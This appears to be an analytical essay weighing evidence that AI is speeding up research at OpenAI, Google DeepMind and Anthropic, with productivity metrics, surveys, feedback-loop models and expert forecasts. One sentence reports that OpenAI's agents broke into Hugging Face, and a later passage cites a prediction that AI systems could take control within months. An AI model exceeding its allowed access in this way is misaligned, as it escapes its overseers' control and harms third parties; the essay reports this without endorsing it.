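| Kind of evidence | Indicator | How it could change without faster software progress |
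|---|---|---|
| Results | Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Some methods become more efficient just because training runs are bigger |
| Results | Scores on a capability index | Training compute grows faster, or developers train for the tests |
| Process | Work done with and without AI in a randomised trial | Other steps hold up the project |
| Process | Share of tasks that agents finish alone | Researchers hand over easier tasks |
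| Process | Staff estimates of their own productivity | People overestimate how much AI helps |
| Inputs | Compute's share of research spending | The company buys chips for other reasons |
| Inputs | Share of code that AI writes | Much of the code has little value |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the first indicator as the percentage by which the compute needed falls each year. Percentages make a speed-up hard to see. Software that becomes 3 times as efficient in a year needs 67 per cent less compute, and software that improves at 2.5 times that speed needs 94 per cent less. If the baseline is 10-fold a year, the same speed-up moves the figure from 90 to 99.7 per cent. A company would do better to publish the yearly multiple or the doubling time.

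A good measurement of efficiency shows how much faster software is improving but not why, since better data, extra compute and new ideas from people can all raise efficiency. Evidence about how the software was developed is better for judging whether AI caused the speed-up, though worse for measuring its size, so a convincing case needs both kinds of evidence.

Inputs are the easiest metrics to count, but they are the weakest evidence of a speed-up. Headcount, another of the proposed metrics, could even be misleading. A company could keep hiring through much of a takeoff while AI takes over researchers' work, because people may become more valuable as long as some steps still depend on them.

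### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI's first account, from September 2026, shows inputs growing very fast. Until June, the company's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In the November figures, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. The median researcher's daily use would have cost about $600 at list prices in August and $2,400 in October.

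This did not make research 11 times as fast. An agent that repeats the same failed fix all night adds as much to these totals as one that finds a serious bug.

Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

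Doubling the success rate doesn't double the speed of the work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At the March success rate, the task takes 2.6 hours of the researcher's time on average, which is 1.1 times as fast as working alone. At the October rate, it takes just under two hours, or 1.5 times as fast. Researchers often rescue an attempt that is going wrong, which saves them more time. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention.

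The gains are also uneven. Agents succeeded 72 per cent of the time at answering technical questions, and slightly more often at monitoring training runs. They succeeded only 29 per cent of the time at building the environments in which models are trained and tested, and slightly less often at work on code that serves finished models. By Amdahl's law, the work that agents can't do will take up a growing share of a project's time.

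Some of OpenAI's evidence concerns how long research takes. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Tests of experimental tools now take one day instead of several, according to TechRadar. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, which allows more experiments even if nobody works faster.

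OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 per cent of their team's compute and 40 per cent of its headcount.

These answers imply a fairly small speed-up. With equal weights for labour and compute, a team that loses 30 per cent of its compute slows to √0.7, or 84 per cent, of its former speed. Someone who is only just willing to lose that compute to keep the agents must think they make the team about 1 ÷ 0.84 = 1.2 times as fast. The answer about headcount gives almost the same result, because on Forethought's figures losing 40 per cent of the researchers would cut progress to about 86 per cent of its former rate. Even if progress fell in full proportion to compute, the agents would make the team only 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.4 times as fast.

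I wouldn't rely heavily on this calculation. Researchers who lost the frontier agents would presumably keep older AI tools, so the answers leave out some of AI's contribution. The trade was also hypothetical. When METR asked technical workers a similar question about pay, the median respondent offered 29 per cent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Some offered more than their whole salary, and METR considers the answers weak evidence. Still, a researcher who thought agents made progress 2.5 times as fast should have been willing to give up much more than a third of the team's compute.

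Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. This comparison closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, so most of these researchers apparently think the model meets that threshold. But the poll gives only a minimum for the model's usefulness, because the researchers weren't asked how much better it is.

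OpenAI published one direct measure of results. On its internal version of ECI, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure is 14 points a year since late 2024. If training compute grew 3-fold a year in both periods, the conversion formula for ECI implies that annual growth in software efficiency rose from 2.9-fold to 4.2-fold, a software speed-up of about 1.35.

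The comparison mixes two indices, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models score higher on its own version. It would be better to apply the internal index to earlier years as well. A long average can also hide a recent jump. If progress had continued at 14 points a year for the first 12 of the 15 months after August 2025, it would have had to run at 26 points a year in the last three months to bring the average up to 16.4. That rate would be more than enough for a 2.5-times threshold. A late jump is possible because agents only began to work more hours than people in June 2026, but one unusually good model could produce the same pattern.

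Safety work also affected the pace. In July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It later restricted work on Astra, and researchers moved much of the compute to other models. Staff time spent on safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September. AI may therefore have increased the total amount of research by more than the capability scores suggest. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use and coding.

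### Google DeepMind's two messages

In its October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole. The company rated the risk from AI-accelerated research as low for now, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026).

The report covers inputs, process and results. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of production code, but developers delegated only 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal research test. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong.

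Google DeepMind measured results with an index of 92 tests. Its models gained 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and 0.118 points a month after that. The newer rate is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference is not statistically significant, so the data can't rule out an unchanged pace. A real speed-up of 1.3 could easily fail to reach significance in a few months of scores, especially if much of AI's help hadn't yet reached a finished model. A confidence interval would have shown whether the data rule out a speed-up of 2.

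Argon scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more investment and compute, not to AI's help. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how much compute Argon used. Google DeepMind also relied on a survey of just 12 senior staff. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* praises the report's length (217 pages) but complains that it often gives scores without enough information to interpret them. Mowshowitz adds that leading companies increasingly rely on such overall judgements, and that these work only if the people making them take safety seriously.

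Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement. Later that month, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google was still "pretty far from the end state", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Pichai called the share of code that AI writes "meaningless" because AI now influences all of it. He instead pointed out that engineers had to undo a third fewer code changes than before, which suggests better quality.

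At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement for the faster development of its models. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* lists four recent Gemini models as evidence of the faster pace but gives no measurement of how much AI contributed to it.

Kavukcuoglu and the October report may both be right. The report's data end in September, and AI's contribution could have grown since then. AI can also be a major cause of progress without making it much faster, if other sources have weakened. But the company has an interest in both statements. Kavukcuoglu is trying to win back customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives him a reason to emphasise self-improving AI, while a finding of substantial acceleration in the safety report could put the company over one of its own thresholds.

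I give the October report more weight because it contains numbers. Google was also catching up with its rivals, so a burst of new models there is weaker evidence for AI's role than it would be at a company already at the frontier.

### What people say about their own speed

Much of the evidence from inside companies consists of people's estimates of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR tested whether such estimates were accurate. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on their own software projects and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster (Dubach, 2026).

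Those developers used early-2025 tools on projects they knew extremely well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. Their mistaken belief about their speed matters more, because if developers can't tell whether a tool has made them faster or slower, a company can't learn much from a quick poll on whether its speed has doubled.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. The raw results suggested a speed-up of 18 per cent for developers who had taken part the first time and 4 per cent for new recruits. But METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure working time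 properly when developers ran several agents at once. METR thought, based on conversations with participants, that AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier.

A trial like this becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so the largest effects may be the hardest to measure this way. The tasks take longer without AI, so METR has to pay for more hours, and fewer good developers agree to work without it.

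METR therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students.

The survey's range of 1.4 to 2 for the gain in value comes from the median answers to three questions. One asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, and they expected this factor to reach 2.5 by March 2027. A labour uplift of 2.5 would make software progress only about 1.6 times as fast if labour and experiment compute have equal weights.

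The answers may well be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower figures than any other group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed gains of 10 times or more on at least two of the questions. It could examine the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only around 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

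In the 2025 trial, developers believed they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed, but their actual speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.4. The same error would reduce the survey's range of 1.4 to 2 to between 1 and 1.4, though there is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error a year later. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may judge a worker's contribution more objectively than the worker does.

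### More code but fewer finished products

Researchers can avoid self-reports by counting what people produce. But the amount of code is a poor measure, because writing code is only one part of making a finished product.

Dubach puts writing code at 25 to 35 per cent of software development work. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Extra code can also slow later steps. O'Reilly reports that the success rate of software builds has fallen to 70.8 per cent, the lowest in five years, and that automated systems for testing new code are becoming a bottleneck.

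The gap between coding speed and overall speed could be larger or smaller in AI research than in ordinary software development. Researchers have to wait for experiments as well as for tests and reviews, but they can also learn what they need from a rough program and throw it away without releasing it. So an AI company can't treat its code output as its speed of research, or use figures from ordinary software development to convert one into the other.

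### Naam's case against extrapolating benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam finds that, on real work, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allows for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

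Naam estimates time horizons from ECI scores, using the rule of thumb that every 5 points doubles the horizon. This gives results 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours. The original AI 2027 scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to 10 times as fast. A nine-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take an OpenAI researcher less than an hour. Naam accepts this but notes that a three- to fourfold gap remains. The messiness of real work could explain much of the rest.

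A gap of this kind isn't by itself evidence against a speed-up, because a speed-up factor compares two rates of progress. If agents' time horizons on real tasks were always 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, and benchmark horizons doubled every four months, agents would reach each horizon on real tasks about 20 months later than on benchmarks, but the rate of progress would be the same.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time lengthened so slowly between June and October. Success rates on longer tasks suggest faster progress. In March, the odds of success halved when task length doubled. If that pattern also held below two hours, March's agents would have succeeded 35 per cent of the time on tasks of about 1.7 hours. October's agents did so on tasks of around six hours, a 3.6-fold increase in seven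 months. That is a doubling roughly every four months, about as fast as recent estimates from METR's benchmark.

Agents seem to have become much more likely to complete a long task, while their reliability on short tasks improved slowly. Both trends are uncertain because the tasks researchers delegate may have changed. The measurements understate progress if researchers gave the agents harder tasks as the models improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail.

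How reliable agents need to be depends on how the company uses them. A researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that succeeds a third of the time, especially if several agents try different approaches at once. A company that wants AI to do research for weeks without supervision needs much higher reliability, since one unnoticed mistake can invalidate all the later work. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts that use benchmark trends to predict fully automated research. It is weaker evidence against reaching a threshold of 2.5, since people and AI could reach that together.

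### What would show a 2.5-fold speed-up

Some published figures can serve as rough tests of whether software progress has reached 2.5 times its old rate. The table shows what those figures would be if it had, and if training compute had kept growing as before. The last two rows assume that coding agents account for the entire speed-up.

| Figure | Latest value | Value at 2.5 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
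| OpenAI's capability index | 16.4 points a year | About 24 points a year |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | 0.118 points a month | 0.16 to 0.18 points a month |
| Compute that OpenAI's researchers would give up to keep their agents | 30% | At least 60% |
| Headcount that they would give up | 40% | At least 60% |

A strong case would need more than one figure. It would start with a company's internal tests of how much compute its methods need, run at several scales, with the same tests for the baseline years. These would have to show methods improving at least 2.5 times as fast as in the baseline years, for six months or more. The company would also have to show that growth in staff and experiment compute explained little of the speed-up.

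Evidence about the process should then point to AI as the cause. The whole cycle, from a new idea to its adoption in a main training run, should be much shorter, and the areas of research where AI helps most should have sped up most. The best evidence would come from teams that lost their agents for a while, either at random or because of a security restriction. If their progress fell to less than half that of similar teams, that would be strong evidence that AI was responsible.

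It would be strong evidence against a 2.5-fold speed-up if agent use kept multiplying for another year while software efficiency stayed on its old trend. A year is long enough for new methods to reach finished models, so a delay would no longer explain the result well. It would also be strong evidence against it if progress sped up just as much in teams that use little AI, or if most of the acceleration disappeared once researchers accounted for spending. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, argue that spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

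The hardest case to interpret would be agents finishing most research tasks while models improve at the old rate. Limited compute for experiments might be slowing progress, in which case AI adds little to the rate. Or good ideas might have become harder to find and AI might be making up for it, in which case progress would slow sharply without AI. A company could distinguish these explanations by giving some teams more compute and taking agents away from others. If the extra compute helped a great deal and the loss of agents made little difference, compute would be the bottleneck.

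## Whether progress keeps accelerating after the threshold

The speed-up factor alone is not enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating. A company whose software improves 2.5 times as fast as before may have had a one-time boost that will wear off, or each improvement may now be bringing the next one sooner.

### Three paths from the same speed-up

Suppose AI makes a company's researchers 6.25 times as productive and then stops getting more useful. With equal weights for labour and experiment compute, software progress jumps to 2.5 times its old rate. But the company then uses up its easy ideas faster, while its staff and compute grow no faster than before, so progress starts to slow.

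In Forethought's median case, software efficiency normally triples in a year and each doubling slows further progress by 16 per cent. On those assumptions, the speed-up factor falls from 2.5 to about 1.8 after one year and 1.4 after three. With the steeper figures of Cunningham and colleagues, it falls to 1.25 in the first year. The company keeps its better software but eventually improves it at roughly the old rate.

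If AI keeps getting better at research, the faster pace can last. Suppose every 1 per cent of software growth improves AI enough to add another 0.6 per cent. That 0.6 per cent adds 0.36 per cent, and so on. Software then grows 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would from staff and chips alone. A company could sustain this 2.5-fold speed-up for many years, but only while it keeps adding staff and chips.

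The 0.6 in this example is the strength of the feedback loop. If the strength is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even if the company never adds another person or chip. Only this third path is self-sustaining. A strength well below 1 is enough to reach a threshold of 2.5.

### The condition for acceleration

The simplest case is a company where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Write S for the efficiency of its software and L for the amount of research labour. A standard model of research makes the growth rate of software depend on both:

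g(software) = constant × L^p ÷ S^β

The number p measures how much extra labour helps, since twice the labour makes progress 2^p times as fast. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice as much labour, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or an equally useful number of better ones. L is therefore proportional to S, and the formula becomes:

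g(software) = constant × S^(p − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves only if p is larger than β, which means that the returns to software research, r = p ÷ β, must exceed 1. This ratio is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In this fully automated case, r is the strength of the loop.

In Forethought's median case, p is 0.3 and β is 0.25, which makes r 1.2. Each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce, and this raises the pace by 23 per cent. Harder ideas lower it by 16 per cent. Together they leave the pace 3.5 per cent higher, so the next doubling takes slightly less time:

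next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The table applies this formula to a company whose software progress starts at 2.5 times its old rate, so its software doubles every three months instead of every 7.6. It assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that computing power and r stay constant, and that p is 0.3.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Speed-up factor during the 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
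|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.3 months | 6.7 months | 1.1 | 46 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 2.9 months | 2.6 months | 2.2 months | 3.4 | 26 months |
| 1.6 | 3 months | 2.8 months | 2.2 months | 1.5 months | 5.0 | 22 months |

During the second doubling, the slowest and fastest cases differ by only about two weeks. With measurements as noisy as today's, a company would need much longer than six months to find out which case it was in. The acceleration is also gradual. At an r of 1.2, software improves a thousandfold in just over two years, but the speed-up factor rises only from 2.5 to 3.4.

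### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the research population, and then makes five adjustments.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
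| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to find methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate of r depends more on the adjustments than on the data. For the first adjustment, Forethought had to guess how many extra AI researchers would be as useful as a model trained with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying r by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought chose 2. Changing only this factor to 1.7 would lower the final estimate to almost exactly 1. Forethought therefore uses a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, and estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that software progress at first accelerates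 after full automation.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for Epoch AI in 2025. For three fields of AI research, the central values of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals ran from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

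Chan and colleagues use averages of these estimates to calculate that each doubling of software would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

This is far more dramatic than anything in the table of doubling times, although the average r behind it is only 1.4. The difference comes from the p of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues' averages imply, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, since researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. With the same r and Forethought's p of 0.3, the tenfold acceleration would take about six years instead of 17 months, and software would have to become almost a trillion times as efficient along the way. So an r above 1 doesn't by itself mean that progress is about to become explosive.

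Chan and colleagues give several reasons the true r could differ from the estimates. The data come from years when compute was growing fast, and some of the apparent software gains may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower once compute stopped growing. The true r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, though no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a brilliant one. Finally, economists have tested these models only on industries that improve by a few per cent a year.

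### The loop before full automation

People still make most research decisions, so a 1 per cent improvement in software raises total research effort by much less than 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers this case. In their condition, the strength of the loop is r, now measured for all research inputs together, multiplied by the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1 per cent.

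If research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, r equals 1. In that case, the loop sustains itself if each extra point of AI capability on the ECI scale raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

One estimate of how close Anthropic was uses the fourfold productivity gain that its staff reported in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the strength of the loop was about 0.56.

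Two assumptions make a large difference to r. The staff were describing their own productivity, but research also depends on compute for experiments. If labour has half the weight, the logarithm of research effort rises by only half as much. And if software normally improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, r is 2.1 instead of 1.

| | Software normally improves 3-fold a year | Software normally improves 10-fold a year |
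|---|---|---|
| The reported gain applies to all research effort | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| The reported gain applies only to labour, with half the weight | 0.28 | 0.59 |

In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. This is lower than any figure in the table but not far-fetched, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the lowest figure in the table falls to 0.14, and the loop would have to be 7 times stronger.

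METR's finding suggests a somewhat stronger loop. Its best estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's software improve about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would. If that pace were steady, it would require a loop strength of 0.47. A weaker loop could also produce it, because growth in training compute also makes AI better at research. So one would expect Anthropic's rate of progress to double with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself.

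The loop may be getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the polls of Anthropic's staff don't clearly show a rise in strength since April. The reported gain tripled by October while the company's models gained perhaps 13 points, so it again grew by 8 or 9 per cent a point. The main reason to expect a much stronger loop is that AI will take over more of the research. If AI eventually does all the research, the loop's strength becomes Forethought's r, which accounts for a fixed supply of chips.

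### Forethought's forecast for full automation

Forethought models a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Several methods gave estimates of the initial speed-up in software progress. A survey of five researchers gave 10 times when it asked for an overall figure and 28 times when it asked about each source of the speed-up separately. A calculation based on how much researchers think less compute would slow them down gave 21, and a simple economic model gave 15. Forethought cautiously chose a lower range, from 2 to 32 times with a median of 8, because less capable AI might already have made some of the easy improvements.

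It then ran many simulations with fixed computing power and different values of r, p, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits of software. Three years of progress in these simulations means as much progress as software and compute together had recently achieved in three years. The last column of the table shows what the initial speed-up would achieve if the pace never changed and software had no limits.

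| Outcome | Probability in Forethought's simulations | Probability if the pace stayed at its initial level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Forethought's main result, a chance of about 60 per cent that three years of progress fit into one, therefore doesn't depend much on whether progress accelerates after full automation. Someone who thinks r is below 1 could still accept that result, because the initial jump is enough to produce it. Someone who expects a small initial jump should reject it even if r is 1.2. Acceleration matters much more for the extreme outcomes in the last two rows.

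The simulations also limit how much software can improve. A person uses roughly 10^24 calculations to learn over a lifetime. Forethought supposes that the first AI system able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 to train, or 10,000 times as many. AI could match human efficiency and then surpass it, for example by learning from better data than people ever see. Allowing for uncertainty at each step, Forethought guesses that training efficiency could still improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. Nobody has seen gains this large. The largest Forethought found in Epoch AI's data was about 100-fold in three years, for models that match GPT-2.

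In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches this ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress stops accelerating. If the ceiling is 11 powers of ten away, this happens once training has become about 70 times as efficient. Progress still stays far faster than before for a long time.

Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. One especially doubtful assumption is that nobody slows the process down to understand what the AI systems are doing or to check that they are safe.

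### What could make progress fade

The most common objection to continued acceleration concerns the compute needed for experiments. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Forethought replies that a fixed supply of chips would make less difference to such experiments than people expect, because the number of nearly full-size experiments a company can run has hardly grown in recent years. AI researchers might also get better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones.

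A related worry is that new methods may help only when training compute also grows. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. Even perfect AI researchers would then soon run out of useful work. But researchers may have found mostly methods that suit large training runs because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't need more of it.

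Compute will probably keep growing too, because companies can spend the revenue from better AI on more chips. This economic loop is slower than the software loop and depends on public consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Data may run short sooner. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Developers already get around this limit in mathematics and coding, where a model can produce its own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a check. Much of AI research also suits this method, since an agent can change a training program and measure the result. The method doesn't suit biology, where experiments on living cells are slow and expensive.

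A shortage of data might therefore restrict the acceleration to some abilities without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI gets rapidly better at AI research but not at most other work. Naam similarly expects AI, which already surpasses people at chess and Go, to surpass them in formal mathematics and parts of coding, but doubts that superhuman ability will spread to everything else without a major conceptual breakthrough.

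Research taste is harder to automate than coding because nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. If AI improves only some parts of the work, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that soon end. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each use half the compute for training a model and AI can improve only one, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Progress might look explosive for a few months and then stall.

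Theoretical work by Davidson and other economists shows that automation can overcome such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough that they don't hold everything else up. Chan and colleagues concede that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard or how much they will matter. Naam has some evidence that much remains to be automated. In OpenAI's data up to July 2026, agents working without help finished only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row only 22 per cent of the time.

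Training runs limit the speed of the loop even if AI does all the research perfectly. Ord calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement. Economists' models with r above 1 imply that software becomes infinitely good by a definite date. Ord proves that this can't happen unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the gains in each generation. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an infinite number of generations fit into four years. If no generation can take less than three months, only 13 fit into the first six years.

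Ord thinks progress could still speed up a great deal. In one path he sketches, AI gradually shortens the generation time, which raises the growth rate from a human pace to a machine pace. Growth then stays at that rate until AI approaches some ceiling and levels off. On this path a company would pass a threshold of 2.5, accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating, with no explosion in the mathematical sense. Ord also warns that nobody can tell from a process's returns over a limited period whether it will explode. For example, monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent looks like the start of an explosion, but the same pattern could continue indefinitely without reaching infinity.

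Companies can shorten the loop by continuing to improve an existing model after its main training run, which takes much less time than training a new one. They can also use some of their software gains to make training quicker. If training becomes 16 times as efficient, a company could cut a three-month run to about three weeks and still use 4 times as much effective compute. Forethought tested a version of its model that includes this trade-off, and the chance of fitting three years of progress into one stayed at about 60 per cent.

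METR looked for such obstacles inside Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major ones in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this conclusion. The finding is useful because METR saw data that other researchers can only guess at. But it concerns whether progress will continue, which is a weaker claim than that progress will accelerate by itself. Readers also can't check the finding because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

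### What forecasters concluded in November 2026

METR's report led several well-known forecasters to expect a takeoff much sooner. Cotra argued that if acceleration compounds, with each better AI system speeding researchers up further so that they build the next one sooner, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

That conclusion depends on how quickly the pace keeps doubling, and METR's data contain only one doubling. Over the next year, Anthropic will make about 3 years of progress at the old rate if its pace doubles once more, and almost 11 years if it doubles every three months. The published scores can't show which is closer to the truth, and Cotra acknowledges some of this doubt with the word "naive".

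The AI Futures Project's forecasters all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030. Mowshowitz reports that they also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

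In a series of talks and an interview, Paul Christiano predicted that AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He advises people to make plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

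These four forecasts are not independent evidence, because they all draw heavily on the same METR report and the forecasters know each other well. Cotra works at METR, is married to Christiano, and received comments on the essay from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Mother Jones reports that most people in the AI safety community still think the most extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

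METR found that progress had sped up, but that isn't enough to support a forecast of superintelligence in 2027. The forecast also requires that AI take over the rest of the research soon. In addition, either the resulting jump must be large or r must be well above 1, and METR has published no measurement of r.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Most forecasters expected less acceleration than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt forecast that AI would make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. That looks low next to METR's best estimates, which imply that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. His forecast isn't clearly wrong, though, because METR's low estimate implies only about 1.2 times.

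In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median probabilities of 20 per cent for the experts and 8 per cent for the superforecasters. If one company's progress has already doubled in speed, those probabilities look too low, although a threefold acceleration hasn't happened yet. According to Mowshowitz, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a fast takeoff, had put the chance of benchmark trends accelerating as much as they did at only about 4 per cent.

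Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. AI 2027 put the superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence about a year later. Naam reads the scenario as implying that by July 2026 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take people about 11 hours. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the task length at that success rate was about 15 minutes that month.

Kokotajlo's group has changed its dates twice. At the end of 2025, it moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, and Kokotajlo said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Less than a year later, he wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all.

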